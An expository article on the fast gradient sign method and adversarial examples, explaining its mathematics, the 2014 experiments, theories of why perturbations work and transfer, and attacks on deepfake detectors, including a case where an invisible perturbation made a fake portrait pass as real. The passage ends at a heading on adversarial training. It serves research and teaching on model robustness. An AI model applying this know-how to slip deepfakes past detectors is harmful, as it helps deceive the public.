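# The fast gradient sign method against image classifiers and deepfake detectors

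## Classifiers, detectors and adversarial examples

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a neural network misclassify it. It moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the network's error, and needs one gradient computation per image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a fast way to generate adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make a model misclassify them.

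Stronger attacks followed within a few years, and several of them repeat the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size. FGSM is still used as a baseline because it takes little compute. Since 2020, researchers have also used FGSM and attacks derived from it against deepfake detectors, which classify a face image or video as real or manipulated. Unlike most image classifiers, these detectors face adversaries in ordinary use, because anyone who makes a deepfake to deceive people has a motive to get it past the detector.

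### From pixels to a loss

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three intensities for red, green and blue. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the usual range of each intensity as 0 to 255. A 12-megapixel phone photo contains about 36 million of these values, according to a textbook chapter from MIT CSAIL. Detectors generally work on much smaller images. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) used images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values each. Dividing each value by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and writing all the values in one row turns the image into a vector, x.

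A classifier is a function that takes an image x and returns one score per class. Its behaviour depends on its parameters θ, which are often millions of numerical weights. The scores, called logits, can be any real numbers. A final operation, the softmax, turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If a detector gives an image a score of 2 for "fake" and 0 for "real", the probability of "fake" is e² / (e² + e⁰), or 0.88, and that of "real" is 0.12.

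The loss, J(θ, x, y), is a number that measures how far the prediction is from the correct label y. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the image above really is fake, its loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If the model had given "fake" a probability of only 0.12, the loss would have been about 2.1.

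Training and attacking both use the gradient of this loss. A gradient is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one quantity increases and everything else stays fixed. The training algorithm computes the slope for every weight, averages over a batch of images, and moves the weights a little way against the gradient so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the slope for every pixel value instead. This is the input gradient, ∇ₓJ, which has 150,528 entries for a 224 by 224 colour image. The FGSM tutorial from PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, describes the attack as changing the input to raise the loss, rather than changing the weights to lower it.

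An entry of +3 for a pixel's blue value means that raising that value by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. An entry of −3 means that lowering it by 0.001 has the same effect. Backpropagation computes all these slopes in one pass, working layer by layer from the output back to the input. The slopes are exact only at the original image and become less reliable as the attacker changes it more.

### How large a change may be

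Without a limit on the change, an attack would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a face with a photograph of a chair. Researchers studying FGSM usually set this limit with the maximum norm. If the perturbation η is the altered image minus the original, its maximum norm ‖η‖∞ is the largest absolute change to any single value. The perturbation budget ε is the upper limit on this norm, so all pixel values may change at once, each by up to ε in either direction, as long as they stay between 0 and 1.

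Goodfellow and colleagues justified the max norm by the limited precision of digital images. An image with 8 bits per value discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should therefore give the same answer when every change is smaller than that, however many values change.

The 0-norm counts how many values changed, and the 2-norm is the Euclidean distance. Raising all 150,528 values by 0.02 produces a maximum norm of 0.02 and a 2-norm of about 7.8, so a budget in one norm gives very little information about a budget in another.

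Papers that use the maximum norm give ε either on a 0 to 1 scale or in 255ths, and multiplying by 255 converts the first to the second. Gandhi and Jain (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors*, set ε to 0.02 for their FGSM attack, which is 5.1/255, or about five steps of an 8-bit file. Two later studies used larger values. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, used 8/255 (0.031), and Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, used 9/255 (0.035), about 1.75 times Gandhi and Jain's value. Serrano and colleagues chose theirs after what they describe as a qualitative study, while Gandhi and Jain tried several values between 0.01 and 0.10 and weighed damage against visible distortion. None of the three papers derived its value from a measured limit of human vision.

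Input rescaling and rounding can both complicate the conversion. Many networks rescale their inputs before the first layer, so a budget stated on the network's own scale differs from one stated on the 0 to 1 scale. The best-known FGSM picture, from 2014, has an ε of 0.007. Goodfellow and his co-authors equate this with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after such a rescaling, although on the 0 to 1 scale that bit is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Rounding matters when perturbations are very small. One of Carlini and Farid's attacks produced perturbations so small that saving the picture as an ordinary PNG file erased them, because the format rounded every value back to the nearest of its 256 levels.

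### The costly search of 2013

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 survey by Yuan, He and colleagues, traces them to spam filters, which senders evaded by adding characters to their messages. It credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with the first gradient-based attacks, on a linear classifier, a support vector machine and a neural network. People could easily tell Biggio's altered handwritten digits from the originals.

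Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that deep networks fail on changes that people cannot see. They framed the attack as a search for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network assign a chosen wrong label l to the image x + r, with all pixel values kept between 0 and 1. In that form the problem is hard to solve, since the label flips abruptly and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. So they minimised a sum in its place:

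c·|r| + J(θ, x + r, l)

The term c·|r| penalises large perturbations, and the loss term falls as the network comes to favour the wrong label. The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the loss and has to be found by trial. If c is too high, the perturbation is too small to fool the network, and if c is too low, the perturbation fools the network but is larger than necessary.

The optimiser was L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses successive gradients to estimate how the function curves, which lets it pick better steps than it could from the slope alone. It works reliably, but each image requires a separate run for every value of c, and each run needs many gradient computations.

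The search also showed that a perturbation computed on one network often fooled other networks, including some with a different architecture and some trained on a different subset of the data. This finding matters a great deal for detectors.

Szegedy and colleagues also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data, hoping to make the model more robust. New examples have to be generated throughout training as the weights change, and Goodfellow and colleagues judged this impractical at the time because it required a computationally intensive optimisation in the inner loop. Making it practical required a method that could produce an adversarial example with about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

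### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's parameters and uses them to compute the input gradient. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks those parameters, so they compute the perturbation on a different model, called the surrogate, and submit the altered image to the target, hoping the perturbation works there too.

Papers often call transfer attacks "black-box", but they differ on what the attacker knows about the target. In Yuan and colleagues' study, the attacker can see the target's outputs. Mamede and colleagues' attacker sees no outputs while computing the perturbation, and Gandhi and Jain's has the target's training data. Some black-box attacks use no surrogate and instead query the target thousands of times. Serrano and colleagues exclude these as often infeasible in practice, and also consider white-box attacks largely unrealistic because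 deployed systems rarely expose their parameters. Gandhi and Jain note, however, that people often build detectors from public, well-known architectures, so an attacker may know a good deal about a detector without having its weights.

An experiment by Mamede and colleagues shows how much the choice of surrogate matters. They trained 60 deepfake detectors and attacked each one with perturbations computed on itself and on each of the others, using AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks much stronger than FGSM. Perturbations computed on the target itself made 99.78% of the fakes it had caught pass as real. Perturbations from another detector succeeded only 7.21% of the time on average, but for 91.90% of the fakes, a perturbation from at least one of the 59 other detectors worked. The 91.90% is an upper bound on a real attacker's success rate, because the attacker would need some feedback from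 the target to know which of the 59 versions to use. Still, the result makes a low transfer rate from a single surrogate rather weak evidence of safety.

### What a deepfake detector does

Detectors encounter four broad types of manipulation. Face swapping puts one person's face on another's body, and reenactment transfers one person's expressions and movements to another. Face editing changes an attribute such as age, and entire-face synthesis generates the face of a person who does not exist.

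Some detectors look for oddities that a viewer could notice, such as irregular blinking. Those in the FGSM literature mostly respond to faint regularities that the generating software leaves in the pixels or in the image's frequency spectrum. According to Carlini and Farid, pixel-level detectors can pick up traces that no person would see, but they struggle with unfamiliar data, and resizing or recompression can disrupt them. Serrano and colleagues consider detectors especially vulnerable to small pixel perturbations because these act at the same level as the traces.

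A detector is a classifier with two classes. Some detectors have two outputs and a softmax, like those of Gandhi and Jain. Others return a single score for "fake", and the operator picks a threshold above which an image counts as fake. This choice is a policy decision, because a lower threshold catches more fakes but also mislabels more real images. Carlini and Farid set theirs so that 5% of real images would be labeled fake, and they note that even this rate is high given how rare synthetic images are in practice.

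A deepfake detector has two classes, so each image has only one wrong label, and the attacker usually wants a fake to pass as real. Carlini and Farid describe a 17-year-old student who invented a candidate for the United States Congress, gave him a face from a website of synthetic portraits, and obtained a verified Twitter account for him. A leading detector of the time rated the portrait 87% fake. After the researchers added a perturbation too faint to see, the detector rated it 99% real.

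An attacker may also want a detector to classify a real image as fake, for instance to discredit a genuine photograph. Carlini and Farid found this error harder to produce. They had to flip the lowest bit of nearly 7% of the pixels to get half of the real images classified as fake, compared with 1% to get half of the fakes classified as real. Gandhi and Jain, like Mamede and colleagues, altered only fake images.

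### Measuring the damage

Take a detector that returns a score for "fake" and calls an image fake at 0.5 or above. Four real photographs score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60. Five fakes score as follows, before and after an attack that leaves the real photographs alone:

| Fake image | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.15 |
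| E | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Accuracy on fakes is the share of fakes that the detector labels as fake. It falls from four out of five (80%) to one out of five (20%). The measure ignores real images, so a detector that called every picture fake would score 100%.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images that the target misclassifies, but papers differ in which images they count. Serrano and colleagues count all attacked images. The detector here misclassifies four of the five, including image E, which it had also missed before the attack, so the ASR is 80%. Mamede and colleagues count only the fakes that the target classified correctly before the attack. These are images A to D, and the detector now misses three of them, so the ASR is 75%.

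The gap is small here only because the detector was already fairly good. If a poor detector misses 40 of 100 fakes without an attack, and an attack gets 6 of the other 60 past it, the attack success rate (ASR) is 46% counting all attacked images but 10% counting only the fakes the detector had caught. Mamede and colleagues had good reason to choose the stricter count, since their 60 detectors were mediocre on a mixed set of manipulations even without an attack.

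That judgement of mediocrity is based on the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of fakes caught against the share of real images wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real image, which is easier to compute by hand. The example has 5 × 4 = 20 such pairs. Before the attack, the fake scores higher in 18 of them, for an AUC of 0.90. Afterwards, it does so in 10, for an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than random guessing. The detectors in Mamede and colleagues' mixed test averaged an AUC of 0.753.

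The AUC covers every threshold, so it can hide what happens at the one an operator uses. If an attack lowered the scores of all five fakes to 0.49 and the real photographs all scored below 0.40, the AUC would be 1 even though every fake would pass a detector with a threshold of 0.5. The AUC can also fall below 0.5, as it did in Carlini and Farid's white-box attacks, several of which reduced it to less than 0.1. An AUC that low means that altered fakes nearly always receive lower "fake" scores than genuine photographs.

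## How the method works, and the experiments of 2014

FGSM assumes that the loss is a linear function of the pixel values close to the image. A short calculation then gives the best perturbation, replacing the slow search used by Szegedy and colleagues.

### The best step within the budget

Let g be the input gradient ∇ₓJ at the original image and η the perturbation. If η is small, the loss of the altered image is approximately

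J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g·η

The attacker cannot change the loss of the original image, so they maximize the dot product g·η = g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ while keeping each ηᵢ between −ε and ε.

Because the limit applies to each pixel value on its own, the attacker can also choose each ηᵢ on its own. If gᵢ is positive, the product gᵢηᵢ is largest at ηᵢ = +ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is largest at ηᵢ = −ε. Either way the product is ε|gᵢ|. If gᵢ is zero, the choice makes no difference, and the sign function, which returns 0 there, leaves the pixel value alone. The whole perturbation is therefore

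η = ε sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), or ε times the 1-norm of the gradient, written ‖g‖₁. No other perturbation within the budget has a larger dot product with g, since every term is already at its maximum.

The attacker moves a pixel value by the same amount, ε, whether its slope is 3 or 0.0003. The attacker can do this because the maximum norm measures only the largest change to any one value, so changing more values by ε does not increase it.

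If the limit is Euclidean instead, so that the 2-norm of η may not exceed ρ, a larger change to one input value leaves less room to change the others. The best perturbation is then η = ρg/‖g‖₂, which changes each value in proportion to its slope, and the predicted gain is ρ‖g‖₂.

For an image of three pixel values with loss slopes of 3, −1 and 0.2, FGSM with ε = 0.01 changes the values by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, for a predicted rise in loss of 0.042. The 2-norm of this perturbation is 0.0173. An attacker limited only by that 2-norm could change the values by about +0.0164, −0.0055 and +0.0011, for a larger predicted rise of 0.055, but the change of 0.0164 exceeds the max-norm limit of 0.01.

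The max norm is a convention, which Tanay and Griffin (2016) call reasonable but arbitrary in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Under this norm, changing one corner pixel by ε counts the same as changing every pixel by ε, although a viewer would hardly consider the two equal. Tanay and Griffin use the Euclidean step instead, but grant that the choice matters little in practice except for the direction it gives.

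### Running the attack

For an image x with correct label y, the attacker does the following:

1. Run x through the network and compute the loss J(θ, x, y).
2. Backpropagate to obtain the slope of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Replace each slope with its sign: +1, −1 or 0.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the image.
5. Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

The last step, clipping, keeps the result a valid image. It also slightly weakens the attack in very dark and very bright areas, because pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 1.

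Clipping is optional in CleverHans, a software library that Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) describe in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. They built it partly because high accuracy under attack can mean either that a model is robust or that the attack was implemented incorrectly. The report could itself lead to such an error, because its formula for FGSM omits the sign function. Anyone who coded the formula literally would get a different attack, in which ε no longer limits the change to each pixel.

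The procedure above pushes the image away from its correct label and accepts any wrong one. In the targeted variant, the attacker picks a wrong label t and lowers the loss for it, which means subtracting:

x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

Goodfellow and colleagues used a step of this kind in an appendix, starting from random noise instead of photographs. Their network classified small colour pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. One step toward "frog" or "truck" always produced noise that the network assigned to that class, while a step toward "airplane" worked 24.7% of the time. The average success rate over the ten classes was 75.3%. The researchers expected lower rates with more classes, because a step toward one class can also raise the score of another.

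When a classifier has only two classes, the targeted and untargeted attacks are identical. The probability of "real" is one minus the probability of "fake", so any change that raises the loss for the label "fake" lowers the loss for "real". The gradients of the two losses therefore have opposite signs at every pixel, and adding the sign of one to the image gives the same result as subtracting the sign of the other.

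### An exact case and a worked example

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, though it relies on an approximation for deep networks. Logistic regression computes a score w·x + b, with one weight per pixel value, and converts it into the probability of one of two classes. The slope of the score with respect to pixel value i is wᵢ for every image, so the linear approximation of the score has no error at any distance. The loss always increases as the score moves in the wrong direction. FGSM therefore moves the score by ε‖w‖₁, the most that any attack with the same budget can achieve. It remains the strongest attack when pixel values are clipped, because each value still moves as far as it can in the harmful direction.

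Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of those altered by the method at ε = 0.25.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" explains the effect using a linear model. If the weights have an average magnitude m and the image has n pixel values, the score moves by εmn. The budget ε stays the same however large the image is, but the movement grows with n, so many negligible changes to the pixels can add up to a large change in the score.

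For example, suppose a detector takes 224 by 224 colour images, with 150,528 values each, and returns a single logit for "fake". Suppose the logit's slope has a magnitude of 0.001 for every value, positive for some and negative for others, and ε is 0.02. Changing one value by 0.02 in the right direction lowers the logit by 0.00002, too little to notice in the output. Changing them all this way lowers it by 150,528 × 0.00002, or about 3.0. A fake that the detector rated 88% likely to be fake, with a logit of +2, would then have a logit of about −1 and a rating of 27%.

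Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If the attacker picks each sign by tossing a coin, the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is √150,528 × 0.00002, or about 0.008. Flipping the label takes a shift of 2, roughly 258 standard deviations. A detector can therefore tolerate camera noise well and still fail under an attack that changes no pixel by more than the noise does.

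The example assumes that all slopes have the same magnitude and stay constant over the whole step. Neither holds in a real network.

### What taking signs costs

Taking signs turns the perturbation away from the gradient unless all slopes have the same magnitude, as in the worked example. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) measures this by the angle between g and sign(g). If no slope is zero, the cosine of this angle is ‖g‖₁/(√n·‖g‖₂). For two pixel values with slopes of 0.5 and 0.1, the angle is 33.7 degrees. In a large image whose slopes follow a normal distribution, the cosine would be about 0.80 and the angle about 37 degrees.

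As long as the linear approximation holds, a single sign step raises the loss more than any other perturbation within the max-norm budget ε. A perturbation that follows the gradient more faithfully has to change some pixels by less than ε. Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the sign function makes attacks biased and inefficient is therefore wrong for a single step under the max norm.

The criticism applies more strongly to attacks that take many small steps. Each step uses only a fraction of ε, so an unsigned step can change some values more than others before it reaches the limit. Cheng and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs with ten steps and an ε of 16/255. For the unsigned version, they rescaled the gradient to the same 2-norm as the sign step and clipped the result to stay within ε. Perturbations computed on the image classifier Inception v3 fooled its successor, Inception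 v4, in 29.4% of cases with signs and 41.9% without. Both versions fooled Inception v3 itself every time, so the improvement was entirely in transfer to Inception v4.

Across the ordinary target networks the researchers tested, the average gain over the plain iterated attack was 9.8 percentage points. The gain disappeared for a version of the attack that accumulates momentum from step to step. A variant with an adjustable scale reached 48.7% on Inception v4, but the researchers chose the scale using success rates on the target networks, which someone attacking an unknown model could not do.

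### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues' well-known picture with ε = 0.007 shows a panda, and GoogLeNet, then one of the best image classifiers, assigned the altered version to a different class. It is a single demonstration, and their paper has no error rate for GoogLeNet over a whole test set. The systematic results are for much smaller images:

| Model | Images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
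|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| MP-DBM (generative model) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |

The shallow softmax classifier is logistic regression extended to ten classes. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. The error rates cover all test images, including those a model misclassifies without any attack, but the maxout network misclassified fewer than 1% of unaltered digits. It assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%, which is more worrying than its error rate under attack.

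On MNIST, the budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the whole range, or about 64 of 255 grey levels, which is a visible change. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it on the grounds that these images are essentially binary, with each pixel either ink or no ink, and that people still read the altered digits easily. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the brightness range. Only the panda image shows the attack at a budget near the precision limit of an 8-bit file.

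They chose several of the models in the table to test rival explanations. Some researchers had suspected that a model trained to represent the images themselves, and not just the boundaries between classes, would resist the attack. The MP-DBM, a generative model of this kind, misclassified 0.88% of ordinary digits and 97.5% of attacked ones. Generative training is therefore not enough by itself, although some other form of it might still help.

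Another experiment tested the suspicion that each network has its own quirks, which would cancel if many networks were averaged. An attack computed on all twelve networks in an ensemble caused an error rate of 91.1%. An attack computed on only one of them still caused an error rate of 87.9% in the whole ensemble, so the other eleven offered very little protection. The twelve shared one architecture and one training set and differed only in the random choices made during training, so a more varied ensemble might do better.

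The RBF network is the exception in the table. Its units respond only to inputs close to a stored centre, so its confidence falls towards zero far from every centre. It still misclassified more than half of the attacked digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks naturally immune, in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled. However, shallow RBF networks generalise poorly, and the researchers could not train deeper ones that resisted the attack without a high error rate on the training data.

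### Is excessive linearity the cause?

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had instead suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny, improbable pockets scattered densely through the space of images, as rational numbers are among the real numbers. They suggested that the strong non-linearity of deep networks made these pockets possible.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers make them this way on purpose because it makes them easy to train. The most common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of these units is piecewise linear. Goodfellow and colleagues also gave evidence that adversarial examples are not confined to tiny pockets, which a single large step would usually miss. They took an image of a 4 and gradually varied ε along the FGSM direction. The logits changed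 in nearly straight lines, and the wrong classifications held over wide, unbroken ranges of ε.

A later proof supports the linear view for simplified networks. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) study networks with d inputs, a single hidden layer and random weights. They scale the input to have a 2-norm of √d. With high probability, the output and the 2-norm of its gradient are then both of order 1, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. One step of roughly constant length along the gradient therefore flips the sign of the output. The step is about 1/√d the size of the input, up to a constant factor, or about 1/388 for 150,528 inputs.

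The proof uses a Euclidean step rather than a sign step, and it does not cover the ways training changes the weights. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to deeper networks, again with random weights. It also explains what such proofs add to older geometric arguments. In high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any region of appreciable size, which explains why adversarial examples are common but not why FGSM finds them so easily.

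The most detailed objection comes from Tanay and Griffin. They accept that a perturbation moves the score by an amount proportional to n, but the score w·x also grows in proportion to n if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. A larger image therefore doesn't make the attack stronger relative to the score. They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Raising it to 99% took a perturbation with a 2-norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the attack was no harder to see in the large images, even though they had more than 50 times as many pixels.

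This result is compatible with the proof for random networks because the two concern different kinds of weights. When a digit is enlarged, the pattern of weights that recognises it grows with it, so the pixels keep contributing to the score in the same proportion. In a random network, the weights are unrelated to the image, and their contributions to the score largely cancel. The attacker chooses the direction of each pixel's change so that all the changes push the score the same way. High dimension therefore helps an attacker to the extent that the contributions to the correct class's score partly cancel, and the formula εmn alone does not show how much they cancel in a trained network.

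Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear classification problem without adversarial examples. Its images measure 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half and either solid black or solid white on the right. A linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly and bases its decision on the right half. To move a black image across the boundary, an attacker has to turn its right half grey, and a person would then also place it between the classes. The classifier is not vulnerable even though it is fully linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension are not enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

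One proposed explanation is that classifiers are vulnerable when the boundary between classes lies close to the data. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values. A boundary can separate the classes well there and still tilt toward the images in directions in which they hardly vary, so that a tiny change in such a direction crosses it. This explanation was worked out and tested for linear classifiers, and it is unclear how much of it applies to deep networks.

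Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the linearity directly. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line crosses from one region into another. They drew lines from test images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified, and from the same images to randomly perturbed versions at the same distance. On MNIST, the median ratio of region density along the FGSM lines to that along the random lines was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. The network is thus usually less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, though not for about a quarter of the images.

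A function can have many regions and still curve little, because neighbouring regions can have nearly the same slopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. They differed by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that they have falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation.

The strict form of the linearity hypothesis, in which the loss follows the tangent plane from the image to its altered version, has been falsified, but FGSM does not depend on it. The true change in the loss equals the dot product of the perturbation η with the average gradient along the line between the two images. The attack will therefore still work if that average points broadly in the original direction, even if the gradient varies widely along the line. A successful attack shows that the gradient at the image remains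 a usable guide out to a distance of ε, but not that the loss rises linearly, let alone that linearity causes the vulnerability. A failed attack shows even less, because it tests only one of the perturbations that the budget allows.

Iterative attacks give further evidence that the loss is curved. The usual one, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small gradient-sign steps and, after each, brings the perturbation back within the budget if it has gone outside. If the loss were linear throughout the budget, the single FGSM step would be optimal and PGD could not improve on it. In practice PGD is clearly stronger, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) takes this as a sign that local non-linearity is a critical factor.

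Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer linear regions over the same distance than ordinary networks did. The trained networks were more robust even though they were more linear, because the damage FGSM does depends on how steep a function is. The predicted damage is ε‖g‖₁, which is small for a function with gentle slopes even if that function is perfectly linear. Greater linearity makes this prediction more accurate but doesn't make the damage larger.

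Some researchers still use vulnerability to FGSM as a measure of linearity, as in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a study of images altered to make them useless as training data. Networks trained on such images became much easier to fool with FGSM, and the paper takes this as confirmation that they had become more linear. That inference assumes the linear explanation, so it cannot be evidence for it. Steeper slopes would also make the networks easier to fool. By this measure, the robust networks of Sotoudeh and Thakur would be rated less linear than ordinary ones, although the count of regions shows that they are more linear.

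### Features that people cannot see

The linear explanation describes how small changes add up, but it does little to explain why a network has steep slopes in directions that mean nothing to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace those slopes to the training data. They define a feature as any function that assigns a number to an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after an attacker makes the worst change the budget permits. Useful features that fail this test are non-robust. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use a non-robust feature as readily as a visible one such as a tail or an ear.

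Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations carry real information about classes. For each training image in CIFAR-10, they chose a wrong label, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it that label, and recorded the wrong label as the correct one. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with dogs called cats and ships called trucks. They then trained a new network on this set in the usual way and tested the network on ordinary images with correct labels.

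A network trained on perturbed images with randomly chosen wrong labels classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gives 95.3%. In a harder version, every image of a class received the same wrong label, so a network relying on visible shapes would learn to be consistently wrong. The network still reached 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of a large photograph collection, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% in the harder version. Only the perturbations connected the training images with their new labels, so they must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images and help to classify them.

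In the random version, a perturbation can also slightly strengthen robust features of the new class. This small effect cannot explain the result of the harder version, in which the visible shapes consistently suggest the wrong answer.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each training image to keep mainly the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they rebuilt the images from the features of a standard network instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the network, which a purely architectural explanation such as excessive linearity cannot explain.

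Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples arise in this way. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that exploit no non-robust features. A new network trained on these examples learns nothing that generalises. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes the sharp division between robust and non-robust features, arguing that non-robust features rely on the same patterns that more robust features capture.

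Researchers still have no consensus on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples, according to Gorton and Lewis (2025) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Gorton and Lewis propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another. In small artificial models, they found that changing the degree of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they showed only that changing robustness changes superposition, which is weaker evidence that superposition is a cause.

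### Why perturbations transfer

If adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets peculiar to each network, a perturbation computed on one network would rarely fool another. The linear view makes transfer less surprising, because the perturbation only has to point broadly uphill on the other network's loss. The invented detector shows how broadly. Suppose an attacker computes the signs on a surrogate, and they match the detector's own signs for only a share of the pixel values:

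| Share of signs that match | Fall in the "fake" logit | Rating after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 88% fake |
| 60% | 0.6 | 80% fake |
| 75% | 1.5 | 62% fake |
| 83% | 2.0 | 50% fake |
| 100% | 3.0 | 27% fake |

The surrogate can get the gradient's sign wrong for one value in six and still bring the image to the threshold. A 60% match has far more effect than random noise, but it is not enough here. With twice the budget, a match of about 67% would be enough, which is one reason transfer rates from studies with different budgets are hard to compare.

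Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that independently trained networks have similar gradients because they all resemble the linear classifier that one would obtain from the same training data. They tested this idea by checking whether different models chose the same wrong class. They computed adversarial digits on a maxout network and gave the ones that fooled it to a shallow softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. The softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time.

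Those figures depend heavily on how often each model errs. Among digits that both models misclassified, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Uniform guessing among the nine wrong classes would produce about 11% agreement. The softmax figure fits the hypothesis well, but the RBF figure is harder to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to a linear component in that network's behaviour, but it would also be high if some digits look more alike than others to any classifier. They claim only that linear behaviour explains a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

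This kind of test cannot work for deepfake detectors because they have only two classes, so two detectors that misclassify the same image always agree on the wrong answer.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to the data. In their explanation, networks trained on similar images learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that manipulates those features fools any network that uses them. If so, adversarial examples should transfer more often to architectures that learn those features better. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images described above, whose perturbations came from ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures are a small sample, and some unrelated difference between them might explain both results. But Nakkiran's examples also support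 the explanation, since he designed them not to transfer and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

Both explanations predict some transfer, but neither predicts a rate. Goodfellow and colleagues expected an example that fools one classifier to have a fairly high chance of fooling another. Mamede and colleagues found an average transfer rate of 7.21% between deepfake detectors, which fits that expectation poorly.

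The strength of the attack they used may be part of the problem. Cheng and colleagues note that repeating the gradient-sign step makes the attack more successful against the surrogate, the network that supplies the gradients, but less successful against other networks. A plausible reason is that each further step follows curvature in the loss that is specific to the surrogate, whereas a single large step depends on the general direction, which other networks are more likely to share.

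## Training against the method: false robustness and fast training

In adversarial training, a model learns partly or wholly from adversarial examples paired with their correct labels. FGSM generates these examples with only one extra gradient computation per batch of images, far less work than the 2013 search method needed.

### The mixed loss of 2014

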